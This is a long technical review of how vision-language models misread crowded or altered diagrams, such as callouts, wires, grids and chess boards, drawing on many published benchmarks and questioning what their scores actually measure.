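Drawings in repair manuals often label each part of a machine with a number, called a callout, and connect the two with a thin leader line. To identify a part, a reader follows its leader line to the callout and looks up that number in a separate table of part names. *Enginuity* (Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,056 of these drawings from ten US military manuals and tested four models on 494 of them.

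Claude Sonnet 4.5 transcribed the parts tables to produce the answer key. Human checkers compared 50 of the transcriptions with the originals and found 819 of 830 items correct.

In the main task, a model gets the drawing without its table and lists every numbered part with a description. The models recovered between 61% and 87% of the item numbers. This score doesn't test whether a model can follow a leader line, because it counts a number as found even if the model attaches it to the wrong part. It also doesn't penalise extra numbers. If the callouts run from 1 to 30, a model could score 100% by reading the 30 and listing every number up to it.

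The lowest score came partly from unfinished answers. GPT-5.2 found 61% of the numbers when asked directly and 82% when told to list the visible numbers first. Kumar and colleagues found that models sometimes stopped after 10 to 15 items in drawings with more than 30. This happened most often with GPT-5.2 and the direct prompt. In these cases, the model may well have been able to read the missing numbers but failed to finish the list.

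Descriptions scored far lower, with a word-overlap F1 between 0.03 and 0.18, but this is weak evidence about reading too. The names are in the table that the model cannot see, so it has to recognise each part from its shape. The score also penalises "self-locking nut" where the manual has "NUT, SELF-LOCKING, HE".

A second task supplies the drawing and its parts tables together, so a model can match a callout to its table row. A domain expert wrote the 60 questions, which cover 12 drawings. Other language models graded the answers from 1 to 5. The average grades ranged from 2.6 to 3.2, with too much uncertainty to rank the four models. Some questions, such as what the part number of item 14 is, can be answered from the table alone, so the grades don't measure only how well models match callouts to rows.

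The most direct evidence about leader lines comes from Kumar and colleagues, who inspected poor answers. They found that models sometimes gave a correct description but attached it to the wrong item number, most often where leader lines were dense and overlapping. A clutter explanation would predict this kind of binding error in crowded areas. However, they did not report how many of these errors they found, and they inspected only drawings on which the models had done badly.

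### Crowded data points

Scatter plots have no connections to trace, but their points can overlap. *A Pathway to General-Purpose Scientific AI* (D'Souza, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by Circi and colleagues on real scatter plots from materials science. Models could recover the axes and legends, but they left out or invented points in dense plots with overlapping markers or fitted curves, and they did worse as the plots became denser.

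Li, Sadekar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLMs for Scientific Information Extraction using the SciEx Framework*, found similar mistakes when they checked data that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from papers on viruses. The models overlooked closely packed points or merged them. The researchers' example comes from a 1985 paper, and they list poor scans and unreadable scales as a separate source of error, so crowding may not be the only problem in plots of that age. Overlap can also remove information, because no reader can recover both markers from the picture if one exactly covers the other.

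The results for curves are more extreme. *MatDeplot* (2026) reports that models recognised the structure of line plots and the general shape of the curves, but at most 1.2% of their predicted curves had an overlap of one-half or more with the true curve. Overlap is the number of pixels the two curves share divided by the number that either curve covers. This test is very strict for thin lines. If the prediction for a three-pixel-wide line is two pixels too high, the overlap is only one-fifth, although a person would hardly notice the difference.

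Models can extract plot data well with a different procedure. *Leveraging Vision Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs for Automated Data Extraction from Plots* (2025) describes a method in which a model extracts the data, writes code to redraw the plot and compares the result with the original. The average error on published examples was around 5% or less. This low average shows that models don't fail on published plots in general, but they could still have trouble with crowded ones.

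### Accuracy by number of labels and arrows

Comparing questions from the same benchmark, with the same task and scoring, is a fairer test of density. SciFigBench allows this comparison for counts of the arrows that enter or leave a module. The table shows the percentage of counts that were exactly right.

| Correct count | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.5-VL-27B | Qwen3.5-VL-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 43 | 50 |
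| 1 | 44 | 79 | 34 |
| 2 | 26 | 47 | 63 |
| 3 | 33 | 24 | 19 |
| 4 or more | 22 | 14 | 13 |

All three models do worst on modules with four or more arrows. Qwen3.5-VL-27B's accuracy also falls faster than compounding errors alone would explain. If it read each arrow correctly 79% of the time, it would get about 39% of four-arrow counts right, but it got 14% of counts of four or more right.

But the models may tend to guess small numbers. Crowding can't explain why Qwen3.5-VL-9B was nearly twice as accurate with two arrows as with one, but a habit of answering "two" could. The larger model's 79% may also include many lucky guesses of "one". The decline is consistent with an effect of density, but the size of that effect is hard to estimate.

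The other breakdowns show no steady decline. Qwen3.5-VL-27B confirmed 24% of real routes that were two arrows long and 28% of those that were five or more arrows long. GPT-5.5's text score was 83 when it had to copy one label and between 66 and 76 for two to six labels, with no consistent trend after the first drop. That breakdown counts only the labels in the question, and the figure may contain dozens of others.

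In the piping study, the one-step method found a smaller share of the tags on the larger drawing but a slightly larger share of the connections. Kumar and colleagues report how many drawings have fewer than 10 labels, 10 to 30, or more than 30, but break down the scores only by type of drawing. Wiring diagrams had the lowest average recall, at 62%, compared with 84% for exploded views, which show a machine's parts spread apart. Kumar and colleagues attribute the lower recall to the lack of ordinary numbered callouts in wiring diagrams, so it isn't clearly an effect of density.

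### Other differences between sparse and dense documents

If accuracy fell steadily as the number of labels rose, the cause could be smaller print rather than crowding. A page has a fixed size, so a figure with more labels usually has smaller print. Kumar and colleagues rendered the manual pages at 200 dots per inch, so a digit two millimetres high is about 16 pixels tall. For questions that need both the drawing and the table, they stacked the pages into one tall image. A letter-size drawing with one table page would be 4,400 pixels high, which Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models tested, shrinks to 2,576. The digit would then be about 9 pixels tall, or about 5 with three table pages. A machine with more parts needs more table pages, so its callouts could become unreadable even if they were widely spaced.

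Dense figures also tend to have harder content. A paper with a complicated method needs more boxes and arrows, and may use unfamiliar symbols, nested modules and several styles of line. The best way to separate these factors is to generate diagrams and change one factor at a time. *FlowGen* (2026) introduces a program for doing this and notes that existing flowchart datasets often lack fine control over graph complexity and drawing style.

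The reference answers may also become less reliable as the number of arrows increases. Annotators can overlook a short arrow in a crowded corner or disagree about whether three lines that merge before a box count as one arrow or three. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some errors and ambiguous cases may remain after human checking. If 2% of arrows are missing at random from the answer key, its count is wrong for about 2% of modules with one arrow and 8% of those with four. A model that read every figure perfectly would then score lower on modules with more arrows.

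## Experiments that vary crowding and layout

A researcher who generates the pictures can move two shapes closer together, recolour a wire or redraw a grid, then ask the same question again. If accuracy changes, the wording of the question can't be the reason. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced BlindTest, an early and influential set of such pictures.

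### Moving simple shapes closer together

In BlindTest's seven tasks, models count how often two lines cross, say whether two circles touch or overlap, name the circled letter in a word, count overlapping circles or pentagons, count nested squares, count the rows and columns of a grid, and count the coloured paths between two stations on a simple subway map. Four leading models of 2024 averaged 58.07% accuracy, against 24% for random guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 77.84%, and GPT-4o scored 50.23%. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues expected people to score 100%.

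The two-circle task is the cleanest test of spacing. Every picture shows two filled circles of equal size, and the pictures differ only in the circles' size, direction and distance apart. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the gap between the circles measured as a share of their diameter.

| Gap | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
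| −0.25 (large overlap) | 98 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| −0.05 (slight overlap) | 97 | 92 | 95 | 64 |
| 0.05 | 18 | 70 | 32 | 82 |
| 0.10 | 34 | 89 | 53 | 95 |
| 0.25 | 67 | 98 | 93 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4o mostly answered "yes" when the circles were close, so it was right about slight overlaps and wrong about slight gaps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned towards "no". Averaging the results for overlaps and gaps removes most of this bias. The models' average accuracy ranged from 58% to 81% for overlaps and gaps of 0.05, and from 83% to 99% for those of 0.25. No picture contained more than two items, so closeness alone made the task harder.

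Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found similar accuracy at image widths of 384, 769 and 1,155 pixels, although a gap of 0.05 between the largest circles grows from about 5 pixels to 14. This counts against a simple shortage of pixels as the cause, unless the companies' software shrank the larger images before the encoder received them.

Results on the line-crossing task were less uniform. As the two lines moved apart, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 38% to 100% and Claude 3 Sonnet's from 19% to 100%. GPT-4o stayed between 29% and 52% with no clear trend, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved only at the widest separation.

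In the letter task, a red oval surrounds one letter of a long word. The models could spell the whole word despite the oval, but they named the circled letter only 79% of the time. When wrong, they tended to name a letter next to it, so they had misjudged the oval's position.

A later version of the paper added simplified pictures with more space between the letters or shapes. Its abstract reports near-perfect accuracy on them, but in the detailed results most models improved and only some reached about 100%. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy at counting circles rose by 63 points. However, moving overlapping circles apart also removes the overlap and the crossings of their outlines, so not all of the gain can be attributed to spacing.

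Some of BlindTest's failures have little to do with crowding. All four models counted five interlocking circles correctly at least 83% of the time, but with six circles, three of them were right 38% of the time or less. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a picture with more than five circles, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues attribute this to the Olympic logo, which has five rings. Three of the four models also counted five nested squares more accurately than four nested squares.

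The subway maps look more like evidence about density, but the score on the simplest maps is a poor baseline for the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 93% to 58% and then 23% as the number of paths leaving each station rose from one to three. If the errors came only from having two or three times as many paths to trace, and were independent, the second and third figures should have been about 87% and 81%. But the question always concerns two connected stations, so the answer on the simplest maps is always one, and a model could get it right without tracing anything.

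Adding items to a picture sometimes made it easier for models to read. GPT-4o's accuracy at counting a grid's rows and columns rose from 26% when the cells were empty to 53% when each contained a word, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 60% to 89%.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also looked for the lost information inside two small open models, Phi-3.5 and the smallest LLaVA-OneVision. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input, to solve the two-circle and line-crossing tasks. The probes were at least 99.47% accurate on vectors taken both before and after the network that connects the encoder to the language model. In these models, the information about the gap or crossing reached the language model, which failed to turn it into the right answer. The experiment covered only two of the seven tasks and did not test larger models or crowded diagrams.

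Published scores for newer models are incomplete. A leaderboard from April 2026, Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind*, lists 61.9 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 40.2 for GPT-5 Nano, but includes no full-size GPT, Claude or Gemini model. Roboflow's *Vision Evals* (2026) covers the strongest models of late 2026, with averages of 89.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 86.5% for Claude Fable 5.2 across five general vision tasks, but those averages do not separate crowded pictures from sparse ones. The BlindTest percentages are best treated as results for older models, though the test's method of changing one distance at a time is still useful.

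### Changing the layout of a graph

The same graph can look tidy or tangled depending on where a program places its nodes. In *VisGraphVar*, Chacón Sartori, Blum and Bistaffa (2024) tested how much this matters, using a generator that varies layout, colours, arrows and node labels. They asked six models to count the nodes and edges in 560 pictures of ten-node graphs, drawn in seven layouts.

All six models did worse on the spectral layout, which places each node according to the graph's pattern of connections. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on it, compared with between 67% and 79% on six other layouts. With a direct prompt, the six models' scores on the spectral layout ranged from 44% for Llama 3.2 to 66% for GPT-4o. This layout tends to put nodes with similar connections close together, so parts of the drawing can become very crowded even though the number of nodes is the same.

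These percentages measure the size of the counting error, not the share of exact answers. The formula divides the average error by the range of the true counts, then subtracts the result from one:

score = 1 − average error / range of true counts

Scores below zero count as zero. Every graph has ten nodes, so the range of true node counts is zero, and the formula uses 1 instead. A model that misses one node per picture therefore scores zero for nodes. If two nodes overlap in many of the spectral drawings, this rule alone could produce much of the drop.

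Chacón Sartori and colleagues included overlapping nodes because real drawings contain them. They report no separate score for those pictures, and they say it is still unclear which visual changes hurt performance. The experiment is good evidence that layout matters, but a spectral layout changes spacing, overlap and crossings together, so their effects can't be separated.

Node labels improved the counts for all six models, by up to about nine points for GPT-4o. The labels might help a model tell nodes apart. They also offer a shortcut, because the nodes are numbered from 0 and a model that finds a 9 can infer that there are ten nodes without locating the rest.

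### Following a line through crossings

To tell which nodes a line joins, a model has to follow the line, and it can go wrong at each crossing. Counting nodes doesn't require this. Where two lines of the same colour cross, they form an X with four similar arms. A reader who arrives along one arm has three ways to leave, and can identify the right one only by the direction of travel.

One wrong choice at a crossing changes the endpoint. The chances of choosing correctly multiply, as they do for the items in a transcription, so a model that is right at 90% of crossings is still on the right line 59% of the time after five crossings and 35% after ten. A second mistake could lead back to the right line, but on a crowded drawing it is more likely to lead to another wrong line.

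Following the wrong line at a crossing can also harm a transcription more than missing a line. If edges 1–7 and 2–5 cross and the model swaps their continuations, it reports 1–5 and 2–7. The list then has two false edges and lacks two true ones, so precision and recall both fall. Because each false edge connects real nodes, a reader can't detect the mistake from the list alone.

Berman and Deng (2025), in *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, tested line-following with generated wiring diagrams. Each picture shows a board with numbered ports and four to ten components. The model must identify which component the wire from a given port reaches. The prompt includes two solved examples and a note that wires never turn where they cross. Random guessing would score about 14%, while a human evaluator scored 99.5% on the standard version.

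The experiment has three versions. In the standard one, each wire has one of five colours. In the second, every wire has its own colour, so a model can find a wire's other end by matching colours instead of following the wire. In the third, all wires are the same colour. Nearly every model did best when each wire had its own colour. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on the one-colour pictures, at only 27%.

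Colour can help a great deal even in the standard version. If seven components have one wire each and the colours are random, a model that picks any component with a wire of the right colour would be right about 56% of the time. High scores on colourful diagrams are therefore weak evidence that a model can trace a line.

Berman and Deng also estimated how each extra crossing changed the odds of a correct answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one). A value of 0.5 in the table means one more crossing halves the odds.

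| Model | All wires one colour | Five colours | Every wire different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| o4-mini | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

All three effects in the one-colour column are statistically significant, as is o4-mini's in the middle column. This pattern would be expected if crossings cause trouble mainly when colour can't distinguish the wires. The other eight models tested on one-colour wires showed no significant effect of crossings, but they may still have trouble with them, because a model that is mostly guessing has little accuracy to lose.

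The distance between the port and the component predicted errors more consistently than the number of crossings did. On one-colour diagrams, each extra 100 pixels multiplied Gemini 2.5 Pro's odds of answering correctly by about 0.43. But long wires usually cross more wires, and length and crossings were not varied independently, so the two effects are hard to separate. Berman and Deng conclude that most of the models can't trace lines, but leave open whether the best three trace them badly or use cleverer shortcuts.

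The other two tasks require a model to combine information from distant parts of a picture. In the scavenger hunt, each coloured shape in a grid is labelled with the name of the next shape to visit. The model follows the labels for two, three or four steps and gives the colour of the last shape. Most models scored close to the 9% expected from guessing, and only o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly exceeded it.

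When asked about a single label, o4-mini read 20 out of 20 correctly, so reading the labels was not the obstacle. In one example it transcribed every label in the grid correctly but made up some of the shapes and colours that went with them. In the first 20 responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, every mistake came from confusing a shape with a nearby one that had a similar colour, label or form. Both kinds of mistake are binding or localisation errors, and both occurred in grids with no crossing lines.

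In the comparison task, models see an object made of two to six shapes and must decide whether the same object appears in a second image, possibly moved, turned or resized. No model did significantly better than chance when the shapes touched. When the shapes were separate, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved by 12 to 17 points. The extra space between shapes may have helped, as it did with the two circles. But the same models improved about as much when the object was not moved or turned, so part of the difficulty is comparing a transformed object with the original.

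The later conference version of *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* reports the same weakness in GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, with scores barely above chance on two of the task variants. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Vision Reasoning on Tunnel Vision, BabyVision, and TRACER-Bench* listed combined scores of 61.8 for GPT-5.2, 56.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 98.3 for humans. These combined scores don't show how much of the gap between models and humans comes from tracing wires.

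### The same grid in characters and in squares

*Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (Levental, 2026) tests whether the number of items is the main problem by drawing each of fifteen grids in two ways. If it is, the two pictures of a grid should be about equally hard to transcribe, because they have the same items in the same places. Each grid has 15 by 15 cells, and between 24 and 94 of the 225 cells are filled. One picture uses a typewriter-style font, with "#" for a filled cell and "." for an empty one. The other uses black squares on white, without gridlines.

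Both versions are images, so the model has to read even the characters from pixels. Levental gave them to Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking through their websites, and told the models not to use code or image-processing tools. The required answer was the same for both images, 15 rows of 15 characters. The F1 scores below count only filled cells.

| Model | Characters | Squares | Difference | Random placement |
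|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 53.8 | about 23% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0% | 39.2% | 44.8 | about 28% |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8% | 28.7% | 34.1 | about 15% |

The last column roughly estimates the F1 score each model would get by reporting the same number of filled squares in random places. Claude did only slightly better. The cell accuracies of 66% to 73% are no better than the roughly 73% a model would get by calling every cell empty.

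Neither the number of filled cells nor the length of the answer can explain the difference. Both pictures have the same number of filled cells, and the character version contains more visible marks because every empty cell has a dot. Levental suggests that the models behave as if they have a precise route for recognising text and a much less precise one for locating other shapes. The experiment measures only the models' answers, so this describes their behaviour and is not evidence of two separate mechanisms.

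In the pictures, neighbouring black squares also merge into one region, and a stretch of empty cells is blank paper, so to transcribe a row, the model has to judge how many cells wide each region is. In the character version, it can go from mark to mark. Levental tested whether gridlines would help, but only for Claude, whose F1 rose only slightly, from 29.6% to 32.6%. The other two models might have gained more.

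In a smaller test on three of the grids, Levental tried two more styles. The first was typed with the standard black and white square characters. These look much like squares with borders, yet the models scored between 69% and 77%. The second had a small "1" or "0" inside each drawn square. Claude scored 79.6% and Gemini 85.7%, and both read the sparsest grid perfectly. Unlike coordinate labels along the edge, which only give a position, these digits change the cells themselves.

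ChatGPT scored 51.1% with numbers inside the squares, below its 73.7% with the square characters but above the roughly 39% that the paper's own figures give for plain squares. It did better with numbers than with plain squares on each of the three grids, although Levental describes the result as a decline. The numbers therefore seem to have helped all three models, though ChatGPT much less than the others.

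Density affected the models differently. With characters, Claude and ChatGPT showed no steady decline as more cells were filled, while Gemini scored between 64% and 100% on the ten sparser grids and between 11% and 46% on the five densest. With squares, Gemini averaged 68% on the five sparsest grids, the highest average of the three models, but scored only 5% to 20% on the others. Claude averaged only 30% on the five sparsest, so it had difficulty with squares even when the grid was not crowded.

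The models also made different kinds of mistakes. Claude reported too few filled cells and put many of them in the wrong place. ChatGPT reported 112 to 133 filled cells on dense grids that had 78 to 94, and sometimes wrote rows of 16 or 17 characters. Gemini repeated small L-shaped patterns across the dense grids, regardless of what the image showed. These differences are lost in an average F1 score, although a model that repeats a pattern may have stopped using most of the image.

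With only fifteen grids and one run per condition, the experiment is weak evidence about individual models. In a second run, Gemini's performance on characters collapsed at a density of 21% instead of 35%, and Levental reports the better run. The websites may also have resized or compressed the images. The large gap found in all three models is more convincing than the smaller differences between them.

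The result may not apply to other boards. In the game study by Wang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read Reversi boards almost perfectly, although they contain discs and no text. It did much worse on Gomoku, whose board has as many squares as Levental's grids. Models can locate shapes on a small board, but they may do worse as the number of rows and columns grows. Levental used only one grid size, so the experiment can't test this.

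### Crowded grids and similar neighbours

*Beyond Counting*, a 2026 AAAI paper by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, introduced EmojiGrid, a larger set of grids with 500 pictures and 29,339 questions. The grids typically range from 4 × 4 to 8 × 8 cells. Most of the emojis are faces, many of which differ only in small details. Zhou and colleagues tested 25 models and compared them with three people on a subset of the questions.

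| | Locate and identify | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.4% | 60.0% |
| GPT-o4-mini | 87.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.5% | 41.3% |

A single misread cell can make a count wrong, so even a low error rate per cell can produce many wrong counts. On a 6 × 6 grid, if models misread 1.4% of cells independently and no two errors cancelled out, only about 60% of counts would be exactly right. Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore get its score while reading each cell fairly accurately, so the low counting scores don't show that models see less when they count.

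EmojiGrid could have provided a good test of density. Zhou and colleagues varied the share of occupied cells, spreading most of the pictures almost evenly between 30% and 100%. But they report accuracy by question type, not by density. The published scores combine results from sparse and crowded grids, so they don't show how much crowding affected accuracy.

*InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) studies similarity between neighbouring objects. It uses 524 photographs, each showing three to six objects of the same kind, such as a row of cars in different colours. A typical question asks for the colour of the leftmost car. A wrong answer that matches another car in the group counts as misbinding. Gemini 3.5 Flash made this error on 5.8% of all questions, and LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, made it on 34.0%.

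About 81% of these misplaced answers matched the object immediately next to the right one. Most groups contain only three objects, so roughly 60% would match an adjacent object even if wrong answers were equally likely to match any other object in the group. Some questions also name a neighbour, for example by asking about the car to the right of the red car. If a model answers "red", it has repeated a word from the question, but the study would count this as an adjacent mix-up.

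Xu, Gao and colleagues next cropped the photographs for 4,261 of the questions to the target object plus a small margin. If competition from neighbouring objects caused the errors, cropping should raise accuracy and reduce misbinding.

| Model | Accuracy, full photo | Accuracy, cropped | Misbinding, full photo | Misbinding, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.9% | 68.1% | 34.3% | 15.2% |
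| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 62.2% | 71.4% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 64.0% | 69.6% | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.6% | 69.4% | 14.6% | 12.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.9% | 66.7% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 71.5% | 71.5% | 7.2% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 74.2% | 71.8% | 8.9% | 10.0% |

Cropping helped the three models that had the most trouble with the full photographs. It had little effect on the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini, and it made InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL-Plus less accurate. The paper suggests that the stronger models may have lost useful context, or that the crops may have changed the scale of the objects in an unhelpful way.

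Cropping the images to a single object also changed the question. "Third from the left" no longer made sense, so the new prompt asked for the colour of the object shown. The weaker models may have improved because they no longer had to find the third object, even if its neighbours had never interfered with identifying its colour.

The cropped results also suggest that the measure counts errors other than misbinding. Gemini's rate was 9.0% after cropping had removed most of the neighbouring objects. A model that calls a dark blue car black would count as having mixed up two cars if another car in the group is black. For the stronger models, some of the apparent confusion between neighbours may therefore be trouble naming colours.

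### Which parts of clutter these experiments isolate

The table ranks the parts of clutter by how well these experiments isolate each one, not by the size of its effect.

| Part of clutter | Best comparison | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing | Two circles at different distances | Little, though the models date from 2024 |
| Similarity | Wires in one colour or in many | Different colours let a model skip the tracing |
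| Number of items | Grids with more or fewer filled cells | Filled squares merge as the grid fills up |
| Crossings | Odds of an error for each extra crossing | Longer wires tend to have more crossings |
| Overlap | Interlocking circles moved apart | Spacing and crossings change too |
| Overlaid labels | Circled letters in a word | The oval surrounds the letter without covering it |

The strongest evidence is for spacing as a cause of failure on its own. Crossings matter most for dense graphs, but the evidence about them is weaker. A direct test would be to draw the same graph twice, once with few crossings and once with many, while keeping the straight-line distances between connected nodes the same, and ask the model for the edge list each time. The number of edges and the correct answer would not change, so a lower score on the drawing with more crossings would be hard to attribute to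 anything except the crossings and the closeness of the lines around them.

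## Experiments with altered familiar diagrams

Some reading errors may come from expectation rather than a crowded image. To test this, researchers make a small change to a familiar picture and check whether the wrong answers match the original. If expectation causes the errors, they should tend towards the answer for the original picture instead of scattering randomly around the correct one.

### Chess positions with one piece changed

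In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) removed or replaced one piece in the starting positions of chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess). They asked five models from the first half of 2025 how many pieces were on the board, or how many of one kind, such as knights. All five had answered every question about unaltered pictures correctly. The table shows their accuracy on the altered boards and how often they gave the number for the normal position.

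| Model | Extended reasoning | Chess | Xiangqi | Both games | Usual number given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | yes | 55.6% | 32.6% | 44.1% | 54.2% |
| o3 | yes | 56.9% | 28.5% | 42.7% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 17.4% | 36.1% | 26.7% | 70.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 7.6% | 10.4% | 9.0% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 11.8% | 5.6% | 8.7% | 80.2% |

The models with extended reasoning, which work through intermediate steps before answering, all did better than the two without it. The two groups also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. On average, the five models gave the usual number 68% of the time, and these answers made up about 92% of their errors.

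Crowding can't explain the drop from 100% accuracy, because the altered boards have as many pieces as the normal ones or one fewer. The perfect scores on normal boards don't show that the models read the boards accurately, since a model can have learned that a chess game starts with 32 pieces.

A model that miscounts could still give the usual number by chance. If one of 32 pieces is missing, a model that counts one too many gets 32. Vo and colleagues avoided this problem in a further test by naming the subject in the question without changing the picture. On the chess and xiangqi positions, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 44.1% to 15.6%, and the share of its answers that gave the usual number rose from 54.2% to 84.4%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 9.0% to 2.4%. Only the wording changed, so it must have caused the extra errors, most likely by making the models rely more on what they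 had learned about the game.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 84.7% on the same altered positions, but Grok 4 scored only 34.7%. The low scores in the table therefore don't represent every model, even among those from 2025.

### Boards with the wrong number of rows

Vo and colleagues also added or removed one row or column on empty chess, xiangqi, Sudoku and Go boards, then asked the five models to count the rows or columns. Average accuracy was 2.26%. No model got any Sudoku or Go board right, and the highest accuracy on any game was o4-mini's 16.7% on chess.

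BlindTest found in 2024 that models are poor at counting rows and columns even on plain grids, but poor counting would produce a different pattern of errors. The right answer here is always one more or one less than the usual number. If a model were off by one equally often in each direction, half of its wrong answers would match the usual number, and fewer would if it sometimes missed by more. In fact, about 96% of the wrong answers matched it. A general tendency to overcount can't explain this, because it would produce the usual number only on boards that had lost a row or column.

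The pictures also contain enough information for a model to do much better. Two Molmo models trained to point at objects scored 61% and 54% on the same boards.

The error is easier to see on a smaller board. In *BYO-Eval* (June 2025), Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni placed one piece on a 4 by 4 chessboard and asked for its row and column, counting from 0. The question included a warning that this was not a real chess game. The only valid answers were 0 to 3, but Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, often answered 7, the last row or column of a normal 8 by 8 board. Its accuracy was 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four rows or columns.

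Clutter is not a plausible cause, because the board had only one piece on sixteen squares. Familiarity with 8 by 8 boards may not explain all the errors either, because the same model also gave positions outside a 3 by 3 grid of playing cards. Some of its errors may come from a more general failure to judge the size of a grid. This was not a general failure of 2025 models, since GPT-4.1 got 83% of the chessboard positions right and was never off by more than one row or column, and GPT-4.1-mini got 98% right.

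Arnould and colleagues found a different pattern when they placed varying numbers of pieces on a board in arbitrary positions. GPT-4.1's counting accuracy fell from 94% with one to four pieces to 54% with 10 to 21. It sometimes counted too many pieces and sometimes too few, with a slight tendency to overcount. On Vo and colleagues' starting positions, about 88% of the same model's errors matched the usual number of pieces. The two studies drew their boards and worded their questions differently, but the contrast is what one would expect if GPT-4.1 had a usual answer to fall back on for starting positions but not for arbitrary ones.

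### Arrows that agree with common knowledge

Many diagrams have no standard version, but a reader can still guess some of their contents. An arrow between a fish and a krill in a food web probably means the fish eats the krill. In *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?*, Hou, Giledereli and colleagues (2024) tested whether such guesses raise models' scores. They generated diagrams with two to nine labels joined by random arrows, and a second set in which arrows joined only words with related meanings. They also collected 1,001 real diagrams from science teaching and similar sources.

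Recognition questions ask which of four items or connections is in the diagram, so guessing would score 25%. Counting questions ask how many there are. The table gives the averages for nine models, mostly from 2024, and the scores of GPT-4o.

| Diagrams and questions | Recognise, average | Count, average | Recognise, GPT-4o | Count, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, text labels | 87.5% | 81.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
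| Generated, random arrows | 58.9% | 52.6% | 76.6% | 70.2% |
| Generated, arrows between related words | 70.9% | 53.3% | 82.8% | 72.9% |
| Real, connections, no knowledge needed | 60.0% | 52.0% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Real, connections, knowledge needed | 68.7% | 54.5% | 84.1% | 72.9% |

The models recognised labels much better than arrows, as they did in the benchmarks. When the arrows joined related words, recognition rose by 12 points, but counting hardly changed. General knowledge can explain this difference. It may help a model that can't trace the arrows guess that "cow" connects to "milk" rather than "ladder", but it doesn't help the model count the arrows leaving "cow".

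The diagrams with related words might also have been easier. Only about 3% of possible word pairs counted as related, so these diagrams may have contained fewer arrows. But fewer arrows should also have made counting easier, and counting barely improved.

Real diagrams show a similar increase when the question calls for background knowledge, such as which animal preys on krill, although the comparison is weaker because the questions differ. In a more direct check, Hou and colleagues removed all the arrows from one food web and then replaced them with random ones. GPT-4o gave the same answers to both of their questions each time, even though the random arrows had changed the right answers. This is only one diagram, but it shows how a model can answer correctly while ignoring the arrows.

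Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *CHIMERA*, looked for shortcuts on a larger scale, with 7,500 diagrams from Wikipedia, of which they used 1,500 to test 15 open models. They estimated the effects of three shortcuts:

- Remembered pictures, about 2%. The models did slightly better on the original diagrams than on redrawn versions that showed the same facts as a plain graph.
- Recalled knowledge, about 5%. The models scored 80.6% when they had to identify items in the diagram, but between 85.7% and 87.7% on questions about relations, background facts and reasoning.
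- Cues in the question, about 15%. With a blank image in place of the diagram, the models still beat the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The blank-image test is the most convincing, because the model has no diagram to read. The estimate for remembered pictures is doubtful because the redrawn versions are node-link diagrams, and trouble with lines would lower scores on them even if the models had never seen the originals. The estimate for recalled knowledge may also be too high. When Chi and colleagues supplied the facts as sentences instead of a picture, identifying items was still the lowest-scoring task, by about two points on average, so some of the gap comes from the questions themselves.

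### Altered pictures and the models of 2026

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8. The images look like photographs, and the altered ones show, for example, a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. The 16 models averaged 91.6% on normal images and 49.5% on altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In about 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual number.

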